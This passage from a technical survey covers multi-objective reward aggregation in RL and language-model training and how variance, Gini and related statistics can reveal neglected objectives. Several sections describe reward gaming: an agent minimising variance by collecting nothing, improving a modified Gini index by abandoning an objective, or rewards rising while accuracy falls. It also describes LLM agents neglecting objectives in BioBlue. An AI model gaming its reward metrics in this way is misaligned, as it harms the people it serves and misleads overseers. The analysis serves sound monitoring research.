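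Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this priority inversion, because a secondary objective overturns the verdict of the main one. A smaller weight on length makes it less common but cannot rule it out. A gate prevents it by giving the wrong answer no credit for length, but the model then learns nothing from the difference between short and long wrong answers. Their alternative, PAPO, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When they conflict, it shrinks the main advantage towards zero without letting it change sign:

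main × (1 − tanh(*α* × |secondary| / |main|)).

Here *α* is the weight on the secondary objective, and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. In the example, the short wrong answer scores just below zero, lower than every correct answer but higher than the long wrong ones. A final step subtracts the group's average, which raises the short wrong answer's score to about +0.18, compared with +0.92 for the correct answers. The correct answers still rank highest, but training may slightly encourage the short wrong answer.

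Montero and colleagues replace the average of the normalised rewards with a soft minimum, which gives the lowest ones the most influence. If *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ are an answer's normalised rewards, its score is

−(1/*k*) × ln[(e^(−*kZ*₁) + … + e^(−*kZ*ₘ))/*m*].

When *k* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as *k* grows it approaches the minimum. The table shows each method's results for the 16 answers, with *α* and *k* set to 1 and before any final rescaling. The sizes of the numbers are comparable only within a row.

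| Method | Correct, too long | Wrong, short | Wrong, too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | +0.85 | +0.85 | −1.10 |
| Normalise, then add (GDPO) | +0.72 | +2.78 | −1.22 |
| Gate on correctness | +0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| PAPO | +0.72 | 0.00 | −1.22 |
| Soft minimum | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.67 |

The soft minimum ranks the answers sensibly here, although it was not set up to treat correctness as more important. It would protect length in the same way if length were the lagging reward.

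On HealthBench, a test that scores medical answers against rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the soft minimum scored 0.254 at its best, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. The gap had widened by the end of training, when the scores were 0.217 and 0.042. But a model trained on a single overall mark from the judge reached 0.242 at its best, so most of the improvement over GDPO did not require separate rewards. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the single mark finished slightly ahead of the soft minimum, at 0.160 compared with 0.152. The soft minimum also depends on a good choice of *k*, and it may amplify the errors of an unreliable grader, because it gives extra influence to the lowest reward regardless of why that reward is low.

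### Later methods and conflicting results

Zheng and colleagues kept normalising each reward separately but adjusted the weights during training. They had found that a reward that seldom varies within a group supplies little signal over a whole batch. Their method, DARA, measures the share of groups in which each reward varies. It divides the highest share by each reward's own share, then multiplies that reward's signal by the square root of the result, with a cap on the increase. If the highest share is 80% and another reward's share is 20%, the second reward's weight doubles.

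In tool calling, DARA's models reached a format score of 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, but final results were much closer. DARA helped more when Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for brief reasoning. The share of outputs in the right format then fell from 97.1% to 94.4% under GDPO, but only from 97.9% to 96.9% under the main version of DARA. Because DARA counts only how often a reward varies, it also strengthens rewards that the model has nearly mastered. *SAW* (2026), which changes the weights during training, also led models to learn format earlier but reach about the same correctness in the end.

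By contrast, *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the rewards that vary most. It normalises each reward and then multiplies it by its original standard deviation, which undoes the division in the normalisation. Within a group, DVAO therefore ranks answers exactly as GRPO does when GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, but it makes smaller updates when the rewards conflict.

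In their experiments, GDPO was the method that neglected an objective. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy and length:

| Method | Correct | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Add, then normalise | 39.0% | 96.4% |
| Normalise, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

GDPO cut the model's accuracy almost in half. Separate normalisation cannot fully explain the drop, because the method in the third row also normalises each reward separately, but without GDPO's rescaling across the batch, and it does about as well as adding the rewards before normalising. GDPO also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3% to 14.7%.

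Zheng and colleagues reran GDPO and DVAO on tool calling. GDPO did better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and slightly worse on a 3-billion-parameter one. They report that 96.6% of the larger model's outputs had the right format after GDPO, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 65.9% for the same model and benchmark. The two papers also report different figures for the untrained model, so part of the gap must come from the test set-up. Because the results differ this much, a developer cannot choose a method from one paper's table.

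Practitioners have also had trouble with separate normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a summary of training logs, describes four attempts at GDPO-style training. None beat a simpler baseline with gated rewards. The paper says this happened because normalising five rewards separately diluted the signal for correctness, and it recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, since one attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable.

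*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different correction, based on how the rewards are correlated, and shows that it can be added to GDPO. When added to GDPO, the correction multiplies the whole update by a single number, so it changes the size of the step but not the balance between objectives.

### Coding agents that must be both useful and secure

Developers can also improve an agent by rewriting its harness, without retraining its language model. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, checks and the program that decides what happens next. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a coding agent's harness and kept the versions that improved on two objectives. The agent's code had to pass its tests and withstand a known attack.

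They tried several rules for deciding which versions to keep. These are the results on the 30 tasks used for the search, averaged over three runs:

| Rule | Works | Secure | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Function only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Function, with a required level of security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
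| Chebyshev | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Selecting for security alone made more of the code secure but did not increase the number of programs that were both secure and working. Requiring a set level of security also helped little, because the rule did not reward a harness for improving beyond that level.

The weighted sum did much better, but it left security 20 points below the level reached with the Chebyshev rule. The main problem was that the weighted sum could be raised through whichever improvement was easier. Under the Chebyshev rule, the score depended on whichever objective had the larger weighted shortfall. The weighted sum also cannot select compromises in a dent in the trade-off curve, but this mattered less because Yu and colleagues found that function and security often improved together. The researchers ran the Chebyshev rule with several sets of weights at once and kept a separate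 harness for each.

The gain is smaller when only usable code is counted. Under both the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, every program that worked was also secure. The Chebyshev rule raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 6.7 points, or about two programs in 30. Two-thirds of its lead in security came from programs that were safe from the attack but failed their tests.

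With the Chebyshev acceptance rule alone, the joint score was 63.3%. Yu and colleagues then separated general improvements from those specific to one benchmark, which raised the score to 66.7%, and let the agent assemble a different workflow for each task, which raised it to 76.7%. They say the acceptance rule still mattered when those two features were held fixed, but they do not credit it with the whole improvement.

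The full system did well on tasks it had not seen. On 30 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash, 66.7% of its programs worked and were secure, compared with 36.7% for the original harness. On a different benchmark with 357 tasks, security rose by 15.5 points, but function fell by 2.0 points.

### When the objectives belong to different people

Normalising each reward separately cannot recover an objective that was lost before any rewards were recorded. This can happen when a developer fits one reward model to preferences collected from different groups of people.

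Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, while the other 20% prefer B nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores A about 1.05 higher than B, whereas a model trained only on the majority would score it 2.2 higher. The minority's preferences reduce the gap, but A still scores higher, so an agent that maximises the pooled reward will give everyone answer A.

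*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early proof that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least a minimum amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

They then measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices correctly:

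| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

At a ratio of two to one, the reward model already favoured the answer the minority rejected more often than the one they preferred. The last column shows the decline because it counts both groups equally. But a developer who tested the 10:1 model on people in the same proportions as the training data would see an accuracy of (10 × 71.6 + 42.0)/11 = 68.9%, slightly higher than the balanced model's.

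Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward model for each group, even if nobody has labelled the groups. The method assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In their tests, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. They then applied the maximin rule by always training the language model on the group it was serving worst.

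On one pair of groups, answers from the resulting model beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. With a pooled reward model and a ratio of 10:1, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Both groups therefore did better without pooling, though the comparison used only 50 prompts. GPT-4 both simulated the people and judged the answers, and there were only two groups with clearly different tastes. Real populations may not divide so neatly, and someone has to choose how many groups to look for.

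Later work has looked for a method between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, studied groups that train a shared model without handing over their preference data. They found that averaging the groups' rewards consistently underserved the worst-off groups, while using the minimum protected those groups but reduced overall alignment. Their method adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has served it so far. It improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28% over averaging, and in most tests it had better overall results than the minimum rule. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

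*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the harm to the reward-learning stage, where averaging hides the minority's preferences before the language model's training begins. Its experiment used controlled data and groups fixed in advance, so it isolates the cause but does not show how large the effect is in a deployed system. The paper recommends auditing the training process for this failure before release, which requires separate results for each group.

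## Measuring variance and inequality across rewards

An audit for neglected groups or objectives needs a separate record of each reward. levitation-opensource's extended version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from Google DeepMind, keeps this record and also logs statistics that measure how unevenly an agent's rewards fall across its objectives. A developer could use such a statistic to search many runs for an abandoned objective. Pihlakas's tests of nine kinds of trained agent, for example, produced 90,000 episodes in each world, too many to inspect one at a time.

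### What the software logs

At each step, the software adds a row to a log file. The row contains the reward for every dimension, the plain sum of those rewards, and running totals of both since the start of the episode. It also contains the size of each reward's unit and a set of metrics, such as how short of water the agent is. Metrics can affect the rewards but are not rewards themselves.

Five more columns measure spread across the reward dimensions:

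- the variance of the rewards for that step
- the variance of the cumulative rewards (the running totals)
- a modified Gini index of the rewards for that step
- a modified Gini index of the cumulative rewards
- the variance of each dimension's average reward per step so far.

If an agent has *n* rewards, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with a mean of *m*, their variance is

[(*x*₁ − *m*)² + (*x*₂ − *m*)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n*.

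The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, compares the gaps between rewards with their mean:

Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*).

If no reward is negative, the index is 0 when all the rewards are equal and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one objective receives all the reward. Negative rewards make the index meaningless. Rewards of 10 and −9 give an index of 9.5, while 9 and −10 give −9.5. With 10 and −10, the mean is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

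To handle penalties, levitation-opensource subtracts the smallest reward from all of them before calculating the index. This leaves the gaps unchanged and turns the smallest reward into zero, so no negative numbers remain. If the smallest reward is *s*, the result is

modified Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²(*m* − *s*)),

with a value of 0 when all the rewards are equal. The documentation describes these calculations only in words, and the formulas here are the standard ones that fit the description. Some programs divide by *n* − 1 at one point where these formulas divide by *n*. That would change the figures below but not the comparisons between agents with the same number of objectives.

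### Steps, totals and averages

Suppose one agent earns (10, 0) and (0, 10) on alternate steps, while another earns (10, 0) at every step. The variance of each step's rewards is 25 for both agents, so the step column cannot distinguish taking turns from neglect. The other two variance columns can:

| Step | Alternating: cumulative rewards | Variance of totals | Variance of averages | One-sided: cumulative rewards | Variance of totals | Variance of averages |
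|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 25 | 25 | (10, 0) | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | (20, 0) | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | (20, 10) | 25 | 2.8 | (30, 0) | 225 | 25 |
| 4 | (20, 20) | 0 | 0 | (40, 0) | 400 | 25 |

After *t* steps, the variance of the averages equals the variance of the totals divided by *t*². It therefore adds no new information, but it lets a developer compare episodes of different lengths. For example, the one-sided agent behaves the same way throughout, but the variance of its totals is 16 times as large after four steps as after one. The Gini index doesn't need this correction, because multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change it.

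Neglect that begins late may not be visible in cumulative totals. If an agent collects only water for 200 steps and only gold for the next 200, its totals may be equal even though it went the second half of the episode without drinking. Pihlakas writes that an agent must balance eating and drinking over some span of time, but doesn't specify how long. A developer can choose a span, such as 50 steps, and subtract each reward's running total at the start from its total at the end. The variance of these differences measures the imbalance within that span alone.

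### What the spread adds to the sum

Suppose two agents earn cumulative rewards of (50, 50, 50) and (140, 10, 0). Both total 150, but their variances are 0 and about 4,067, and their Gini indices are 0 and 0.62. A developer who saw either statistic next to the sum would know that the second agent earned its rewards very unevenly.

In BioBlue's harvest task, language models divided a fixed harvest between two objectives. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one attempt with totals of (1,076, 154) and another with (659, 571). Both add up to 1,230, but the variance is 212,521 for the first and 1,936 for the second. The ordinary Gini index also differs clearly, at 0.37 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

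To summarise many attempts, a developer should calculate the variance of each attempt and then average those variances. GPT-4o-mini's failed attempt at the same task had a variance of 240,100, so the average for the two failures is about 226,000. Averaging the models' totals for each objective first would give a variance of only 210, because the models favoured opposite objectives and their imbalances nearly cancel.

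The mathematics models of Yuan and colleagues, trained with three rewards, provide another check. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The last row shows the researchers' own method, AMRP, which shifts weight during training towards rewards that are low, unstable or not improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Variance | Gini | Modified Gini |
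|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 208 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Plain sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 715 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 18 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The model trained on the plain sum has the highest average, even though its accuracy fell by 18 points. The variance across rewards more than triples for that model and falls sharply for the one trained with AMRP. The ordinary Gini index rises only slightly under the plain sum, because the mean rose along with the gaps between rewards.

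### A flaw in the modified Gini index

The modified index in the last column is almost the same for all three models, and it is lowest for the one that neglected accuracy. This happens because the smaller total is subtracted from both, which leaves one objective with zero and makes the index 0.5 for any two unequal totals. In the two attempts by Claude 3.5 Haiku, (1,076, 154) becomes (922, 0) and (659, 571) becomes (88, 0), so the collapse and the near-perfect attempt both get an index of 0.5.

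With three rewards, the index can vary, but it still does not depend on how large the gaps are. It depends only on where the middle reward lies between the other two. The index is 0.67 if the middle reward equals the lowest and 0.33 if it equals the highest. Rewards of (50, 50, 50.001) therefore give 0.67, which is higher than the 0.62 for (140, 10, 0).

As a result, the index can improve when the worst-served objective gets worse. Suppose an agent's rewards change from (10, 5, 4) to (10, 5, 0). The variance correctly rises from 6.9 to 16.7, but the modified Gini index falls from 0.57 to 0.44 because the middle reward is now halfway between the other two instead of close to the lowest.

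For any number of objectives, we can write the index as

1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *G*,

where *G* is the ordinary Gini index of the other *n* − 1 rewards, each measured from the smallest. The lowest value it can take for unequal rewards is therefore 1/*n*. An agent gets this value when it serves all its objectives equally well except one, which it abandons. In a world with seven reward dimensions, complete neglect of a single objective could produce an index of only 0.14, whereas tiny differences among all seven could produce a much higher one.

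Penalties can also make the modified index rate a starving agent better than a healthy one. Pihlakas's world of food and drink has six dimensions, for eating, drinking, and too little or too much of each. The hand-written rules scored 16.12 there. If this came equally from eating and drinking, with no penalties, two dimensions are at 8.06, four are at zero, and the index is 0.67. GPT-4o-mini scored −185.50, most likely because it never ate or drank. In that case, the two shortage dimensions are at −92.75, the other four are at zero, and the index is 0.33. Variance ranks the two agents correctly, at 14 for the hand-written rules and 1,912 for GPT-4o-mini.

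A developer could correct the Gini index by subtracting a fixed baseline, such as the lowest reward an agent could earn on each objective. In the harvest task, the models started with 110 units of A and 120 of B and could not lose any. Subtracting those amounts from the results of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two attempts gives (966, 34) and (549, 451), with Gini indices of 0.47 and 0.05. The gaps between rewards can still be compared across attempts because the baseline is the same for each.

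### Units and intended inequality

Even a correctly calculated statistic can suggest a problem where there is none, because the designer doesn't always want equal rewards. According to levitation-opensource's *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*, the worlds that contain both metals give a larger reward for gold than for silver. Suppose each piece of gold earns 3 points and each piece of silver earns 1. An agent that collects 20 pieces of each has rewards of (60, 20), with a variance of 400 and a Gini index of 0.25, even though it treated the metals alike. An agent that collects 10 pieces of gold and 30 of silver has rewards of (30, 30), so its variance and Gini index are both zero.

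The software logs each reward's unit size, and dividing the reward by it gives the number of pieces. Someone still has to decide whether equal numbers are the right goal when one metal is worth three times as much as another. The same question comes up when one dimension records coins and another records injuries, since no unit conversion makes equality between them meaningful.

The variance can also rise when every objective improves. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, scored 8.5 on accuracy, 19.9 on format and 68.5 on length before training. After training with AMRP, it scored 18.6, 97.2 and 97.1. The variance of the three scores doubled, from 677 to 1,371, so a developer who treated rising variance as a sign of harm would have rejected the improvement.

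In BioBlue's harvest task, the rewards for the two objectives differ slightly even in the best possible result. An agent earns the most by finishing with 615 units each of A and B. Because B starts ten units ahead, the agent then earns a logarithmic reward of about 173 for A and 164 for B. To earn equal rewards, it would have to finish with about 588 units of A and 642 of B, which would slightly lower its total reward. The loss would be larger if the objectives started at very different levels or if one were much harder to increase than the other.

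### Equal neglect and objectives nobody measured

If an agent neglects every objective equally, its rewards have no spread. Cumulative rewards of (2, 2, 2) and (50, 50, 50) both have a variance and Gini index of zero. This could easily have happened with the agents that apparently neither ate nor drank. If their designer had logged one combined score for food and one for drink, both would have been −92.75, and every spread statistic would have been zero. The designer can see the problem in the variance only if the shortage penalties are logged as separate dimensions from the other rewards.

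One remedy is to combine the spread with the total. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) does this with Sen welfare, which multiplies the total by one minus the Gini index. Rewards of (50, 50, 50) score 150, rewards of (140, 10, 0) score about 57, and rewards of (2, 2, 2) score 6. However, a score of 57 could come from an agent that did moderately badly on everything or from one that did very well on only one objective.

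Spread statistics also don't show which objective the agent is neglecting. The variance is the same whether an agent has plenty of gold and no water or plenty of water and no gold, so the developer has to look at the separate rewards to tell which it lacks. An alarm set at a fixed variance therefore responds the same way to both shortages, even if the lack of water is more urgent.

An agent's scores can improve even as it harms something nobody measured, such as the trampled flower bed. Suppose an agent earns (6, 6, 6) for food, drink and gold while leaving the flowers intact, and (10, 10, 10) after it learns to take a shortcut through them. The sum rises from 18 to 30 and the variance stays at zero. Neither figure reflects the damage because none of the three rewards measures it.

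In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps optimising an incomplete reward in a world with limited resources will eventually make the person it serves worse off without limit, because it takes resources away from the attributes that the reward omits. One of their remedies is to let the person update the reward as the results become clear, which requires someone to check the actual results as well as the logged rewards.

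A developer can at least log outcomes that the agent isn't rewarded for. The gridworlds software could, for example, count surviving flowers as a metric without rewarding the agent for them. Logging helps only with harms that somebody has thought of, however.

### When the agent can see the statistics

levitation-opensource includes the variances and Gini indices in the agent's observations as well as in the log. An agent does not gain anything by lowering a number merely because it can see it. The information may even be useful, since an agent that wants balanced totals must know what it has already collected. But the software also gives the agent its cumulative rewards, which serve this purpose better, because a variance of 25 does not tell the agent whether to look for food or water.

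The statistic becomes dangerous when it affects the agent's reward. An agent trained only to minimise variance could succeed by collecting nothing. Adding the sum of the rewards to the score only partly fixes this. Suppose the score is the sum minus a quarter of the variance. An agent with rewards of 5 for food, 4 for drink and 15 for gold scores 17.8, but if it leaves one coin behind, reducing its gold reward to 14, it scores 17.9. It gives up gold without gaining any food or drink, so the resulting policy is not Pareto-optimal.

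The soft minimum that Montero and colleagues use to train language models avoids this problem. They show mathematically that it acts as a smooth penalty on variance. When the rewards are close together, it approximately equals the average minus *k*/2 times the variance, where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. But the exact formula always gives a higher score when one reward rises and the others stay the same, so an agent never benefits from leaving a coin behind.

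The modified Gini index would be a worse target than the variance, because an agent with rewards of (10, 5, 4) could improve the index by letting the last objective fall to zero, as in the example above. The agent could learn to do this through ordinary trial and error, without being deceptive.

BioBlue shows that an agent may also fail to respond to a good measure of imbalance. Alongside the harvest rewards, Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the models a separate penalty based on how far each total was from the average of the two. They subtracted a tolerance of one unit from each distance, added the results and halved the sum. By the last step of Claude 3.5 Haiku's failed attempt, the penalty was 460, while the harvest earned less than one point of reward. The model still put all ten units into A. It read the penalty as text and had not trained on it, so the result doesn't show what training on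 such a penalty would do.

A developer can hide the statistics from the agent. Pihlakas designed the newer grid worlds so that researchers can hide an alignment score from the agent, and withheld all rewards from GPT-4o-mini during its test. But hiding a statistic does not fully prevent it from becoming a target. If developers train 100 agents and keep the ten with the lowest variance across rewards, they are selecting for low variance even if the agents never see it.

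### Separate curves and bad episodes

The simplest alternative is to plot each reward separately. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) advises researchers to track the objectives individually when evaluating a policy. The practice is well established in language-model training. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) plots every reward beside the total for two models, one that reviews scientific papers and one that replies to reviewers. The rewards for format and tool use levelled off within about 100 steps, while the reward concerning hallucinations (invented content) improved slowly for the rest of training. The separate plots show which rewards the later gains in the total came from.

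Separate curves also help a developer find the cause of a problem. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and test results fall, it recommends first checking the components of the reward and what the model is doing.

Separate curves become hard to read with many objectives, though. Siddique and colleagues plotted each species separately in their two-objective wildlife task. For tasks with more objectives, they also reported the coefficient of variation, which is the square root of the variance divided by the mean. It is 1.28 for (140, 10, 0). Like the Gini index, it stays the same if all the rewards double and is unsuitable when the mean is close to zero.

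An average curve can hide rare failures even when the developer plots each objective separately. If an agent earns 10 for drink in 95% of episodes and nothing in the other 5%, its average is 9.5. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* recommends looking at the whole distribution of results, for instance with a measure that focuses on a chosen percentile instead of the average. If the developer averaged only the worst 5% of episodes for each objective, the drink score would be zero. Looking beyond the overall average matters in the grid worlds, where some DQN agents failed badly in a small share of trials.

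Publishing the separate scores also lets other people apply their own priorities. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that a benchmark with several objectives should report all of them for every model. If the benchmark also combines them into a ranking, it should do so explicitly, so that others can propose different trade-offs. The paper acknowledges that comparing models becomes burdensome when there are very many measures.

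### Targets, welfare measures and hypervolume

If the designer knows how much of each objective is enough, they can log the largest shortfall from those levels. For an objective with a target *T* and a reward *x* below it, the shortfall is (*T* − *x*)/*T*. An agent that scores (140, 10, 0) against a target of 40 for each objective has shortfalls of 0%, 75% and 100%, so the log would show the third objective as the worst served. Neglecting all the objectives equally would trigger an alarm, but collecting gold beyond its target would not. Homeostatic objectives also need a check for excess. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the targets, and a bad choice produces false alarms or false reassurance.

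The Atkinson index, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, lets the developer decide how much inequality matters. It builds on a family of averages that Sorensen and colleagues suggest for combining different people's preferences:

*w* = [(*x*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *x*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

With *α* = 0, this is the ordinary mean, *m*. As *α* grows, low rewards count for more. At *α* = 1, the formula becomes the *n*th root of the product of the rewards, which is Nash welfare, and in the limit of large *α* only the lowest reward counts. The Atkinson index, 1 − *w*/*m*, is the share of the total reward that an agent could give up without lowering *w* if it divided the rest equally.

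With *α* = 1, the index is 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failed attempt and 0.003 for the near-even one. Its strictness is adjustable, but it requires non-negative rewards and is still zero when all objectives are neglected equally. Recording *w* itself distinguishes equal neglect from equal success, since *w* is 50 for (50, 50, 50) and 2 for (2, 2, 2).

Researchers who train agents on several objectives often report hypervolume instead. Hypervolume is the size of the region between the results of a set of policies and a chosen reference point, usually an estimate of the worst possible result. Felten, Alegre and colleagues explain in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that such measures usually rate a set of policies, and that the field has not agreed on which measure suits which problem. Even when the hypervolume is large, the policy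 someone chooses from the set may neglect an objective.

For a single policy, hypervolume is just the product of its distances from the reference point. The table compares the measures on three sets of rewards, with zero as the reference point and a target of 40 for each objective:

| Measure | (50, 50, 50) | (140, 10, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 150 | 6 |
| Variance | 0 | 4,067 | 0 |
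| Gini index | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Atkinson index, *α* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sen welfare | 150 | 57 | 6 |
| Largest shortfall | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Hypervolume | 125,000 | 0 | 8 |

The largest shortfall is the only measure that shows both failing agents to be close to total failure on an objective and shows no problem with the first agent. This is because, unlike the other measures, it uses information about acceptable levels.

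### Predicting which objective will fall

All these measures describe rewards the agent has already earned, but *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a rule that could provide a forecast. It shows that a small training update improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Lu and Jiang studied language models in which training improved some objectives while others got worse. They found this problem across the classic scalarisation methods, though its severity varied greatly between models.

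The four translations from the earlier example had readability scores of 9, 3, 7 and 5 and accuracy scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their sums were 9, 4, 8 and 5. The covariance with the sum is 4.5 for readability and −0.25 for accuracy. Training on the sum should therefore raise readability and lower accuracy, which a developer could see before making the update. Normalising each reward before adding them makes the covariance for accuracy positive, at about 0.24.

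This diagnostic shows which objective is at risk and doesn't require a target. But a group of four answers gives a very noisy estimate, so a developer would have to average over many groups. The rule also describes the effect of a small update, and a series of updates may change the model enough to reverse the sign of the covariance.

If an agent supplies its action values, the gridworlds software logs the value the agent assigns to moving onto each kind of tile. A falling value for water tiles might also be a sign, before the drink score drops, that the agent is starting to neglect drinking.

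### Whether the logs give an earlier warning

No published study appears to have tested whether logging variance or inequality helps developers notice neglected objectives sooner. Pihlakas's grid-world tables list average totals but no measures of spread. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found BioBlue's failures by reading step-by-step logs.

Among the attempts printed in BioBlue, Claude 3.5 Haiku's near-even one ended with a variance of 1,936. An alarm set just above that level would have gone off at step 17 of the same model's failed attempt and at step 11 of GPT-4o-mini's. An alarm based on total harvest would never have gone off. But the variance level was chosen in hindsight, and two failures are too few to estimate how often the alarm would miss a collapse or go off for no reason.

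A simpler alarm would have worked about as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested nothing for B from step 11 onwards. A rule that flagged any objective with no harvest for five consecutive steps would have detected this at step 15 and identified B. In the task with two bodily readings, an alarm set at 20 units above the target would have detected GPT-4o-mini's most extreme failure at step 10, when the second reading was 24 units above target.

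The mathematics run in which accuracy collapsed supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues give the accuracy and the total at steps 35 and 40, but not how the remaining points were divided between format and length. Whatever the division, the variance must have risen between those steps, from at most 0.135 to at least 0.161, while accuracy fell by about two-thirds. A developer could have confirmed the collapse from the variance, but would have seen it at least as easily in the accuracy curve.

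A proper test would need many runs in which reviewers had already marked when neglect began. Researchers could then compare how soon each statistic raised an alarm, how many failures it missed and how many healthy runs it flagged. They would need to set the alarm thresholds on one group of runs and test them on another. Pihlakas and Kuriakose have published the raw BioBlue logs, including the successful attempts, so a small version of this test would not require new experiments.
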